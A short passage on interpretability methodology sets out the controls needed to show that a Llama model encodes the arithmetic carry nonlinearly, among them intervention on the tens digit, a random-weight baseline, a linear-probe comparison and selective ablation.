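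A researcher arguing that the carry is encoded nonlinearly would need to propose a specific formula for it, fit the formula on some pairs of numbers, and use it to change the tens digit correctly on others. The same procedure should fail on a copy of Llama with random weights. A linear method with a similar number of parameters should fail to find the carry, but it should succeed at the same layer on something known to be linear, such as the sum. Removing the proposed carry should damage additions that need one without affecting the others. If it damaged both equally, the formula would probably have captured something else.
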